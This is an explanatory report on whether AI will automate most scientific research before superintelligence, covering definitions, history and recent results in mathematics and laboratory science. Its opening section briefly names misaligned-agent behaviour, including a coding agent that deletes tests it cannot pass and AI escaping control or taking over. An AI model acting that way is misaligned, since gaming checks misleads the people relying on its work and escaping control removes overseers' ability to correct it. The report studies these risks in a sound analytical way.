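# Will AI automate most scientific research before superintelligence, and is that transition a larger near-term risk than a misaligned agent?

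## What exactly is being claimed?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already do part of the work of science. They search the literature, propose hypotheses, write and run code, and in some laboratories choose experiments and carry them out with robots. The first part of the claim is that AI will take over most research before anyone builds a superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every cognitive domain, including research and strategy. The second part is that the resulting rush of discoveries would be a greater near-term threat than an AI system that pursues goals of its own. People who accept both parts expect the first great shock from AI to come from science and technology moving too fast, before any machine escapes control.

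"Research" here means work that produces new knowledge or techniques in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, from choosing a question to checking the result. "Near-term" means roughly the next ten years.

The question contains a claim about order and a claim about danger, and either could be true without the other. Suppose AI does most research by 2032 and no superintelligence exists yet. New drugs would still have to wait for clinical trials and new machines for factories, so governments might well keep up. If they did, the claim about order would be right and the claim about danger wrong. Or suppose a superintelligence arrives while people still do most of the science, and it obeys its owners. Within a year or two, those owners could have more new weapons than any treaty covers. The claim about order would then be false, but the danger would still come from new discoveries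 rather than a misaligned agent. A much smaller acceleration in the wrong fields could also be dangerous, since AI could make it easier to engineer a virus without automating half of all science.

### The two dangers, and the bar for superintelligence

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting on its surroundings. A misaligned agent is one whose goals or conduct depart from what its developers and users intend. Examples range from a coding agent that deletes the tests it cannot pass to takeover, in which misaligned AI gains control that people cannot reverse.

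Transition risk is the danger that science and technology will advance faster than defences and institutions can adapt, whether or not any AI is misaligned. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give the fullest case for taking it seriously. They argue that AI able to substitute for human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in under ten years. They worry that human thinking and official schedules would not speed up with the technology. AI takeover is one of the ten challenges they list, along with new weapons of mass destruction and extreme concentrations of power. Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is the related but stronger claim that, at some attainable level of technology, civilisation will be devastated by default unless governance improves greatly.

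The two dangers overlap in practice. An agent with goals of its own might design a pathogen, which would be both a misaligned act and a dangerous discovery. We can classify most cases by asking whether the harm would have happened even if every AI had done exactly what its user asked. If so, it counts as transition risk. Examples include a terrorist using an obedient assistant, even though its developer never wanted to serve terrorists, and an arms race between states whose research systems all do what they are asked. Some cases involve both dangers, such as when competition pushes people to hand too much control to an agent that then misbehaves.

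Which comes first also depends on how superintelligence is defined. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), requires a superintelligence to outperform large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. Its example is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence should reliably beat them, in perhaps a tenth of the time. By that definition, AI could automate most research long before it became superintelligent. The economist Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today*, applies the word to present systems, which would mean that superintelligence came before the automation of most research. This report uses an intermediate definition, which is outperforming the best individual humans in almost every domain.

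The claim that automation comes "before" superintelligence could also be about either what AI can do or what it actually does. A superintelligence exceeds the best humans at research by definition, so the ability to automate at least the intellectual side of research cannot arrive later than superintelligence does. This makes the claim about ability true almost by definition. But a company could build a superintelligence while most of the world's scientists still ran their own experiments and analyses. The claim about order therefore has to be about work that AI actually does, and it is only interesting if the gap between the two events is long enough to matter.

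That gap depends heavily on AI research and development (AI R&D), the work of producing better AI systems. AI systems might come to design and build their own more capable successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. An intelligence explosion would be the rapid, self-reinforcing rise in capability that followed. Genewein and colleagues contrast exponential growth, where capability rises by a constant percentage each year, with hyperbolic growth, where the percentage itself rises as capability does. In the simplest version of hyperbolic growth, capability A obeys dA/dt = kA², with k a constant. The solution is A(t) = A₀/(1 − kA₀t), where A₀ is the starting capability, and it becomes infinite at t = 1/(kA₀). No real system does that. Frictions typically slow growth well before that point, producing an S-shaped curve, but nobody knows where the slowdown would come for AI. If an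 explosion started early, superintelligence could arrive while humans were still doing most of the work in biology and chemistry.

### What counts as "most research"

A research project has roughly seven stages: choosing a question, forming a hypothesis, designing a study, executing it, analysing the results, checking them and communicating them. The stages differ in how easily anyone can tell good work from bad. A task is verifiable if people or programs can check its result easily and reliably, and the standard example is a machine-checked proof. Whether a question was worth asking is not verifiable in this sense.

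"Research automation" is the share of research work that AI does without a person doing it, and the size of that share depends on the unit. Take an invented project in cell biology that would have cost people 1,000 hours:

| Stage | Hours if people do it | Who does it now |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | 40 | Person |
| Hypothesis | 40 | AI |
| Design | 80 | AI |
| Execution at the bench | 600 | Person |
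| Analysis | 120 | AI |
| Checking | 70 | AI |
| Communication | 50 | AI |

If each stage counts as one task, AI does five of the seven tasks, or 71%. It does 360 of the 1,000 hours of work, or 36%. Measured by whole projects, it does 0%, because the project cannot be completed without a person. Someone can therefore correctly say that AI does most of this research if they count tasks, or none of it if they count projects. In pure mathematics, which requires no lab work, all three percentages could be high at once.

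A count of tasks depends on how finely the work is divided. If AI does the analysis, splitting "analysis" into ten tasks raises AI's share. A count of whole projects is easy to inflate, since a system could complete most of a year's projects by writing a million trivial papers. Hours are more reliable, provided the set of tasks stays fixed, like the basket of goods in a price index. From here on, this report therefore uses hours: AI has automated most research when it actually does, without a person doing them, the tasks that filled more than half of the working hours in STEM research before AI was involved. Figures that count tasks or whole projects are labeled as such. The measure leaves out new kinds of research that people never did, and it ignores quality beyond requiring that the work be good enough to replace a person's.

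The claim also does not require AI to run science by itself. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, grades systems by how much people still intervene. At Level 0, AI is an ordinary computing tool. A Level 1 system does one bounded task, and a Level 2 system strings several together while people keep stepping in. A Level 3 system selects and runs experiments and updates its model, but people have fixed the question and the permitted actions. A Level 4 system runs a research programme inside a broad domain that people chose, and a Level 5 system picks the important problems and invents its own methods. AI could take over more than half of all research hours without any system above Level 3. King also distinguishes autonomy from merit, since a Level 3 system might make an important discovery while a Level 5 system produced trivial or wrong work.

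### Where the idea came from

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good called it "the last invention that man need ever make", and organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good* includes his forecast that it would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. The forecast was wrong, but his argument is still the standard one. In it, the machine takes over research because it is already superintelligent, whereas the question here is whether AI will automate most research before superintelligence exists.

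Laboratory scientists, by contrast, automated parts of research with machines that nobody would call generally intelligent. King traces this work to DENDRAL, a Stanford program of the 1960s and 1970s that inferred the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometry data at an expert's level. A later program, BACON, rediscovered forms of known scientific laws by searching numerical data for constant ratios and products. King and colleagues then built Adam, a robot that studied the genetics of yeast. Adam held its background knowledge and a set of competing hypotheses in formal logic. It chose experiments that would distinguish between the hypotheses, ran them with laboratory robotics, interpreted the data, revised the probability of each hypothesis, and repeated the cycle. King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through such cycles, though that claim comes from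 one of its builders. Its successor, Eve, applied a similar cycle to early-stage drug discovery, using each round of results to choose the next tests. Both robots worked in very narrow domains that people had set up for them, but within those domains they automated the cycle of hypothesis and experiment decades ahead of any general intelligence.

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applied the same thought to AI's own development. In the slides for *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) described research and development as "a bunch of tasks to automate". In the book-length version, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argues that as developers automate the tasks of AI R&D one by one, AI technology improves AI technology across a whole system of tools and teams, not inside one program that rewrites itself. The end state is a comprehensive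 set of AI services, including one that develops new services. Each can be superhuman and still bounded. For example, a translation system might draw on vast knowledge of the world but use it only to translate. Since the services could already supply any new capability, a self-modifying agent would add little, and Drexler expected such agents to "follow rather than lead".

Drexler hedged this more than later summaries usually suggest. He wrote that people would probably build general agents anyway unless someone prevented it, that there was no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that the services could empower bad actors even without a rogue agent. His prediction about the form AI would take has held up only partly. Many of the research systems in King's survey are agents built on general-purpose language models that plan, use tools and revise their plans. But they commonly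 split the work among specialised components for planning, literature search, coding and criticism, which looks much like what Drexler described.

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave the idea its best-known name. *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* described a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA: AI that can do essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. It could be one system or a collection, with some AIs writing papers, others judging them and "manager" AIs allocating the work, and it could be narrower than a general intelligence. Karnofsky expected explosive scientific progress from PASTA and named two separate ways for that to end badly. The systems might have objectives of their own, or they might produce technology, such as devastating bioweapons or robot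 armies, that humans then use for their own purposes. This report compares these two dangers, which Karnofsky did not rank.

However, PASTA is a far higher bar than "most research". Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, conceded that automating 99% of what science needs could be very different from automating all of it. If AI could propose experiments but not run them, or run them but not get regulatory clearance, the last 1% might become a bottleneck, limiting the pace of the whole because it can't be sped up as much as the other steps. This weakens the link between the claim about order and the claim about danger, because AI could do more than half of research, measured in hours of work, and the rush of discoveries might still not come.

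### Why the order matters

The idea that machines could escape human control goes back at least to Alan Turing. In a 1951 passage quoted in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*, he thought that machines would soon surpass human powers and that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In the classic version, a single agent improves itself, becomes far stronger than everyone else and acts on goals nobody meant to give it. Safety then comes down to getting the goals right while people can still correct them. In the scenario that runs from King to Karnofsky, the new powers could be spread over many laboratories, companies and states. Solving alignment would then not be enough, because perfectly aligned systems would still give dangerous tools to people who want them. The two scenarios can also combine, since automated research is an obvious way to build the agent that escapes.

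Whether superintelligence or broad research automation comes first changes what is worth doing now. *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares the two cases. If an intelligence explosion arrives in a world much like today's, the priorities are automating safety research and perhaps preparing a coordinated slowdown, and most other problems can wait for superintelligent help. If research speeds up across the board first, waiting is a mistake. Governments may be struggling to keep up, different groups may hold power, and the useful early work is on legal frameworks for roughly human-level agents and on keeping a balance of power among people. Differential technology development (speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones) also has more to offer in that case, because there is time to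 build and use the protective ones.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against waiting for aligned superintelligence to solve these problems, because some challenges will come before it does. Some remedies, such as agreements to share power, are also only feasible before anyone knows who will end up with that power. Forethought adds that we have reason to favour early problems, since people in the future can work on the later transitions but not on the first one. It grants that this doesn't make the earliest problem the most important, because small transformations tend to arrive before big ones.

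## How much of mathematics and theory can AI do?

AI has taken over more of the research in mathematics than in any other field, mostly in the second half of 2026. As late as August, AI's greatest mathematical successes were answers to questions posed by Paul Erdős, a prolific twentieth-century mathematician, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). In September, an internal OpenAI system produced a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid motion always have smooth solutions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) lists this proof first among recent results. The Riemann hypothesis, then arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics, was resolved in November.

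### Counting solved problems

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) gives the best measure of the change. Damon Binder, who studies AI risk at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the most-mentioned ones were resolved in each period. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) quotes another count from the same analysis, for the top 300. AI systems, or people working with them, resolved 88 of those problems in 2026, while people working without AI resolved seven.

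Ranking by mentions has the advantage that no AI company chose the list. But it favours famous problems that are easy to state, and most mathematicians spend most of their time on other things. The figure of 88 out of 95 (93%) counts whole problems, and it combines what AI did alone with what people did with its help. Nobody has published the equivalent figure in hours of work.

djbinder found no support for some people's suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. They suspected this because a single number can refute a claim about all numbers, and a fast machine can try a great many. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The proportion is nearly the same in the largest single batch of AI results, where *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted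 78 counterexamples among 372 results, or 21%.

OpenAI released that batch on 6 October. Its 722 manuscripts included a proof of the unique games conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard even to solve approximately. The next day, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (2026) that, if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had advanced more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades. OpenAI said that a single agent working from a single prompt had generated almost all of the results, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

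However, the model produced results for only 372 of the about 4,000 problems OpenAI posed, a success rate of 9%. OpenAI classified 63% of these results as full solutions, or about 6% of the problems posed, and another 27% as solutions to special cases. By the time Leech and colleagues wrote, OpenAI had also withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which they consider normal for frontier mathematics. They put the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost about as much as successful ones, each full solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000, which is still well below a postdoc's annual salary.

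### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A result from later in October, on a problem called 3-SAT, shows in more detail what AI did and what people still had to do. The problem starts with a set of on-off switches and a list of rules, each naming three switches and a position for each. A rule holds if at least one of its three switches is in the named position. The problem is to determine whether any setting of the switches makes every rule hold. Engineers can translate many practical problems into this form, including some in chip design and scheduling. The obvious method is to try all the settings, but n switches have 2ⁿ of them. Ten switches have about a thousand settings, and a few hundred switches have more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

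Cleverer methods existed, but the time they needed still grew exponentially. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that this was unavoidable. Under their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), there is some constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn). If c were 0.1, for example, every ten extra switches would double the minimum time. A stronger version, SETH, concerns k-SAT, where each rule names k switches. Under SETH, for every ε > 0 there is a k for which k-SAT cannot be solved in time 2^((1−ε)n), so as k grows, no algorithm can do much better than trying every setting.

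Nobody had proved either hypothesis, but researchers had used them to show that many other problems were hard. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog Fortnow writes with Bill Gasarch, gives an example. If ETH is true, trying every group of k people in a social network is essentially the best way to find k who all know each other.

On 26 October OpenAI announced that ETH was false. Its model had found an algorithm that, for any fixed k, solves k-SAT with n switches and m rules in time

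(n + m)^O(1) · 2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))).

The first factor is polynomial, so only the exponent in the second matters here. That exponent divided by n is proportional to log log n / √(log n), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. For any positive constant c, the exponent is therefore eventually smaller than cn, which contradicts ETH. SETH implies ETH, so SETH is false too. Results that relied on these hypotheses could still be true, but the hypotheses no longer support them.

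In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, Anthropic (2026) reported that an internal Claude model had found the core of an algorithm similar to OpenAI's on 16 October, with no human input. The model wrote 14 million tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) in the process. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

Both companies also had the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a small, trusted program checks every step against fixed logical rules. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound than the paper, but that bound still refutes ETH. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, compared the formal statement with the intended one and found it correct. Szeider also calculated that the algorithm tries every setting, as brute force does, on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The observable universe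 has only about 2^266 atoms, so no real input is large enough for the algorithm to help with scheduling, code-breaking or any other practical task. It also gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables.

People simplified the proof very quickly, but understanding it properly is taking longer. By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a version that gave up some of the speed for clarity. OpenAI had asked Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, to lead the outside effort, and Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi themselves, according to 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, an article in China Science Daily. Impagliazzo called the first version OpenAI sent them completely unreadable, so the group prepared a clearer one before publication. They planned a fully human-readable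 proof, an online review meeting by the end of the year and another in person in 2027. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes such manuscripts as "a form of raw research data".

### Shortest paths, permanents and the Riemann hypothesis

Two other hardness assumptions were disproved earlier in October. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and researchers believed that solving it took time close to n². The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the conjectured limit was n³. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. For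 a list of a million numbers, the new 3SUM exponent would save about 1% of the time even if the algorithm had no overheads, so this result's value is also theoretical.

The proof of VP ≠ VNP is a bigger result. Since the late 1970s, computer scientists have treated this problem as a warm-up for P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. VP ≠ VNP concerns formulas. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices, the two are still sums of the same products and differ only in their signs. The determinant's minus signs allow a shortcut that computes it in roughly n³ steps for an n × n matrix. On 23 November Anthropic released an AI-written proof that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because over ordinary numbers no polynomial number of additions and multiplications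 is enough to compute it. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) describes the release and the reaction. OpenAI followed with its own proof, and both companies supplied Lean versions.

The Riemann hypothesis is that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on a single line. If it is true, mathematicians can estimate how many primes lie below a given number about as accurately as they could hope to. The proof of 20 November involved a person much more than the ETH refutation did. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, thought of combining two techniques that worked in a simpler setting, and guided the search for the right analogue. Internal Claude models then did most of the technical work, some of it in areas that Alpöge had not mastered.

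Checking that proof took about a day. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein reports running all 175,187 files of the Lean version, some 17 million lines, through Lean's checker at the University of Waterloo. A second, independently written checker then went through the 1.5 million declarations on which the theorems depend. Neither checker found an error. But explaining the proof is much harder than checking it. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, written with help from three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

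### Tests with known answers

Benchmarks test a narrower ability than open problems do, because their writers already know the answers. FrontierMath, run by the research group Epoch AI, consists of unpublished problems with definite answers that a program can check. When Epoch launched FrontierMath's hardest level, the research-level Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch had declared the tier saturated.

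Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, ran a similar test in theoretical physics. They gave GPT-6 Astra 50 well-defined calculations from unpublished research, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3. They had originally marked several of its answers wrong, but the errors turned out to be in the human solutions.

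One model scored 98% on one set of research problems, while OpenAI's unreleased system scored 9% on another. The main reason for the gap is probably that someone has already solved the benchmark problems, so the methods exist and the answers are within reach, while an open problem may need an idea that nobody has had. Both kinds of problem are already stated precisely, and in physics, getting to a precise question is often much of the work. An OpenAI project on the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles and most of their forces, also started from an existing idea, which was a way to define the theory on a lattice, a grid of points that stands in for continuous space. GPT-6 Astra helped turn that idea into a detailed proof, according to OpenAI's *Science* page.

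So AI can do nearly all the calculations that theorists can specify in advance, at least when the task would take a person about a day. In a field where people spend most of their hours on such calculations, AI could already take over more than half of the work. These tests don't measure whether theorists actually hand that work over.

### Why theory went first

Theoretical work suits AI partly because theorists need no laboratory and much of what they know is available as text. But the most important reason is probably that people and programs can check proofs with little effort, which helps AI in two ways.

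Fast, automatic checking makes it practical to train a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and the training process makes successful attempts more likely. This requires grading millions of attempts. Lean can grade a formal proof, and a short program can grade a calculation with a known answer. Training would be far too slow if grading each attempt required a professor or a six-month experiment.

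A proof checker can also filter a trained model's attempts. If a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^N, or 95% for 300 attempts. A checker lets you run all 300 and keep whatever passes. Otherwise you would have to find about three good proofs among 297 bad ones, which may take longer than proving the theorem yourself. The website Left to Solve offers 57,410 open problems to anyone with an AI agent and relies on a proof checker to decide what counts as a solution. Repeated attempts only help if the model has some chance of finding a proof, and plenty of problems may be out of its reach.

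A checker also lets people divide a huge job among agents they don't trust. The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries, and its human proof takes up about 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) reported that dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, had produced a complete computer-checked version in 24 days. Each agent could work on its own piece, because Lean would reject any piece that did not follow from the others. The work uncovered errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

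However, Lean confirms only that a proof establishes a formal statement. People still have to check that the statement means what they think it means. When Leech and colleagues looked at the October release, 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. This checking is manageable because a statement is usually far shorter than its proof.

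Some things are also awkward to formalise. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Claude had little trouble formalising the clever part of a textbook theorem about randomised algorithms. The hard part was showing that a computer can do some simple operations on strings of bits in a reasonable time, which is so obvious that Fortnow had not mentioned it when he explained the proof in January 2025. Yet this obstacle may not last long either. Between the post's first draft and its publication, OpenAI released a Lean proof of one of the results that had prompted it, and Fortnow added that readers might want to ignore the whole post.

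Checking cannot be the whole explanation, since more than half of the October results came without a complete formal proof. Models also draw on far more mathematics than any one person knows. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick, replacing a geometric object with one from a different branch of mathematics. Sauer had used it in a paper on curvature, and it then appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems.

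### What people still do

People still choose most of the problems. The 4,000 that OpenAI posed were already well-known open questions, and someone had to notice that each was worth asking. Some mathematicians want more say in that choice. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, mentions the Association for Human Mathematics, which condemned the October release partly because mathematicians had not asked for it. Aaronson had little sympathy with that complaint.

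It is less clear whether AI can build new theories than whether it can settle questions within existing ones. P versus NP is the obvious test, and it remains open. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow argues that the problem needs new techniques that AI will not come up with on its own. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), from December, advises anyone expecting AI to settle it soon "don't hold your breath". Fortnow's expert judgement is worth taking seriously, but he admits to having been badly wrong before. In 2022 he thought it would be a long time before AI could even fill in the details of his proofs, and within five years it was finding proofs itself. The Riemann proof is also evidence against the idea that AI only recombines what is already known, although a person supplied much of its strategy.

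Mathematics also involves explaining proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that as a new graduate student in 1985, he spent many hours on a difficult manuscript until he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition behind the proof instead, and he had none to give. A Lean certificate leaves everyone in roughly that position, knowing that the theorem is true but not why, or what else the same idea might be good for.

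Aaronson thinks this matters in practice. He knows of no direct practical uses for the October results, but he has no doubt that if the relevant mathematicians understood all 372 papers, they could do new and sometimes useful things with the ideas. He notes that the alternative is to leave the understanding to AI as well. That has partly begun. Rubinstein wrote his guide to the Riemann proof with AI, and Fortnow finds Claude better at writing up proofs than OpenAI's unreleased model.

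Universities are already changing how they judge researchers, because AI makes papers easier to produce and makes it harder to tell what the author contributed. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) recommends guidelines from a group of theory faculty. The group proposes that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them.

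Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), three researchers at MIT, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. These answers describe expectations, not lost jobs, but almost all of them came in before OpenAI released its 372 results on 6 October.

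## How much of laboratory science can AI do?

AI now does much of the reading, proposing and analysing in laboratory science, but very little of the physical work. Typically, people choose a problem, a system suggests what to test, people run the experiment, and the system analyses the data. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) reports that AI has made slower gains in biology than in mathematics or physics because biology depends on lab work. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) adds that each test of a biomedical hypothesis is slow, costly and only partly informative. A biologist given hundreds of drug suggestions has to pick a handful to test, whereas a model can run hundreds of attempted proofs through a checker.

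### Finding new uses for existing drugs

The best-documented examples are two systems that appeared in Nature in May 2026. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's system, a team of agents built on its Gemini model. A scientist states a goal in plain language. Some agents generate hypotheses, others criticise them, and a ranking agent compares them in pairs. Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, like a chess player's, which rises when it wins a comparison. The system then revises its hypotheses and compares them again.

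The team first asked Co-Scientist for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists reviewed 30 top-ranked suggestions and picked five for laboratory scientists to test on cancer cells. Three inhibited the cells, but they weren't entirely new ideas. One, binimetinib, had already shown limited benefit in a clinical trial with heavily treated patients, and Co-Scientist proposed using it earlier in treatment.

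The team then set Co-Scientist the harder task of finding drugs with no previous evidence against this cancer. Experts chose three of its suggestions to test, and one, KIRA6, worked. It reached half its maximum effect at 10 nanomolar in one line of leukaemia cells, compared with 180 nanomolar in a control line without leukaemia. This 18-fold gap is encouraging, because a cancer drug should work at doses that spare other cells. In two of the other three leukaemia lines, though, the figures were 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so KIRA6 was weaker against those cells than against the control cells. Across both tasks, four of the eight drugs tested affected leukaemia cells in a dish. Experts had filtered the suggestions both times, so 50% isn't Co-Scientist's own hit rate.

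To study liver fibrosis (scarring), experts picked three of Co-Scientist's hypotheses about molecules that control which genes are active. Drugs aimed at two of these reduced scarring in small pieces of liver tissue grown from human cells, without poisoning the cells. One of the drugs, vorinostat, already has US approval for a type of cancer.

For the third problem, microbiologists had already worked out, but not yet published, how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic-resistance genes reach so many species of bacteria. These pieces of DNA use the tails of many different viruses to get into new hosts. Given minimal background information, Co-Scientist ranked the same explanation first after two days. This is good evidence that it can reach a real discovery, but the microbiologists had already done some of the hard work by finding a question that was important and answerable.

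Despite these successes, experts only slightly preferred Co-Scientist's outputs to those of three ordinary language models. They ranked the four systems' outputs on 11 research problems from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but a random ordering would have given 2.5. The models compared date from around the start of 2025, and Gottweis and colleagues expect newer ones to do substantially better.

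The other system, Robin, comes from FutureHouse, a San Francisco organisation that aims to automate discovery. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave it only the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers, listed ten possible mechanisms and chose one to target, the way certain cells behind the retina normally swallow debris. A drug that made these cells swallow more might help. Robin then reviewed about 400 papers on that idea and proposed 30 drug candidates.

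People tested the top five and gave Robin the data. A compound called Y-27632 increased swallowing, so Robin suggested measuring gene activity in the treated cells. The measurements showed a threefold rise in the activity of a gene that helps cells export fats. Robin also proposed a second round of drugs, and people tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, which is approved in Japan for glaucoma.

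The version in Nature, *A multi-agent system for automating scientific discovery* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2026), adds a second successful candidate, an experimental drug called KL001. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) reports that the project took two and a half months, from the first idea for Robin to the submitted paper, and that human researchers carried out the physical experiments. All the evidence so far comes from cells, not patients.

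Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased swallowing 7.5-fold, while a human analysis found an increase of only 1.75-fold. The difference would matter to anyone deciding whether to pay for a clinical trial. The experiment used flow cytometry, which measures cells one at a time, and the analyst has to decide which readings come from healthy single cells. Robin can run its analysis ten times and look for a consensus, which reduces random variation but doesn't correct a mistake repeated in every run.

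Robin's first success also had a precedent, since its literature search had found a single paper showing that Y-27632 helped these cells swallow more. Connecting facts like this is less impressive than producing a wholly new idea, but it could still be very useful. Ghareeb and colleagues give examples of drugs that found new uses long after the underlying insight, 22 years later in the case of ketamine. A system that searches the whole literature might shorten such delays even if it never produces an original idea.

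### Research that runs on a computer

AI can cover more stages of research when an experiment is just a program. *The more you automate, the less you see* compares seven "AI scientist" systems and lists only the first version of The AI Scientist as covering every stage from hypothesis to peer review. That system, made by the Tokyo company Sakana AI, works in computer science. It proposes a modest question about machine learning, writes and runs the code, and drafts a paper. In 2025 Sakana submitted three papers by the second version to a workshop at a major machine-learning conference. Reviewers scored one highly enough for acceptance, and the company withdrew it as planned. Workshops have a lower bar than the main conference, so the paper was roughly equivalent to a minor but publishable result.

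Google's Empirical Research Assistant does one stage of research, which is writing software to analyse scientific data. People supply the data and a score to maximise, and the system writes many programs, runs them, and develops variations on the ones that score best. Aygün and colleagues (2025) reported in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* that it had found 40 new methods for analysing data from single cells, all better than the top human-made methods on a public leaderboard. Because the leaderboard scored methods quickly and reliably, this task was closer to mathematics than to most of biology.

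Kosmos, from FutureHouse's spin-off Edison Scientific, starts with a dataset and an open-ended goal. In a run of up to 12 hours, it reads about 1,500 papers and executes about 42,000 lines of code. Mitchener and colleagues (2025) asked independent scientists to check statements from its reports, and 79% were accurate. Accuracy was over 85% for statements about data analysis but only 58% for those that interpreted the results. Kosmos therefore saves scientists a lot of time on analysis, but they have to be most careful with its conclusions, which are the most interesting part.

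Agents can sometimes run studies on people as well. In *Closing the Empirical Loop*, a master agent coordinates specialists that handle the method, data analysis and figures for research with human participants. This suggests that agents' ability to do research depends on whether software can reach the thing being studied, not on whether the research is empirical.

Even the computer-based systems depend on people to decide which results to believe. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research automation, puts Google's Co-Scientist and The AI Scientist at a level where AI does substantial work but people verify it. It describes current systems as strong at searching, drafting and coding, and much weaker at validating results, rejecting bad directions and making work reproducible.

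### Designing proteins

General-purpose models have also started to design molecules, which used to require specialised AI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes tests in which the models had to design small proteins that bind to a chosen target. Many drugs work by binding to a protein in the body and blocking or changing what it does.

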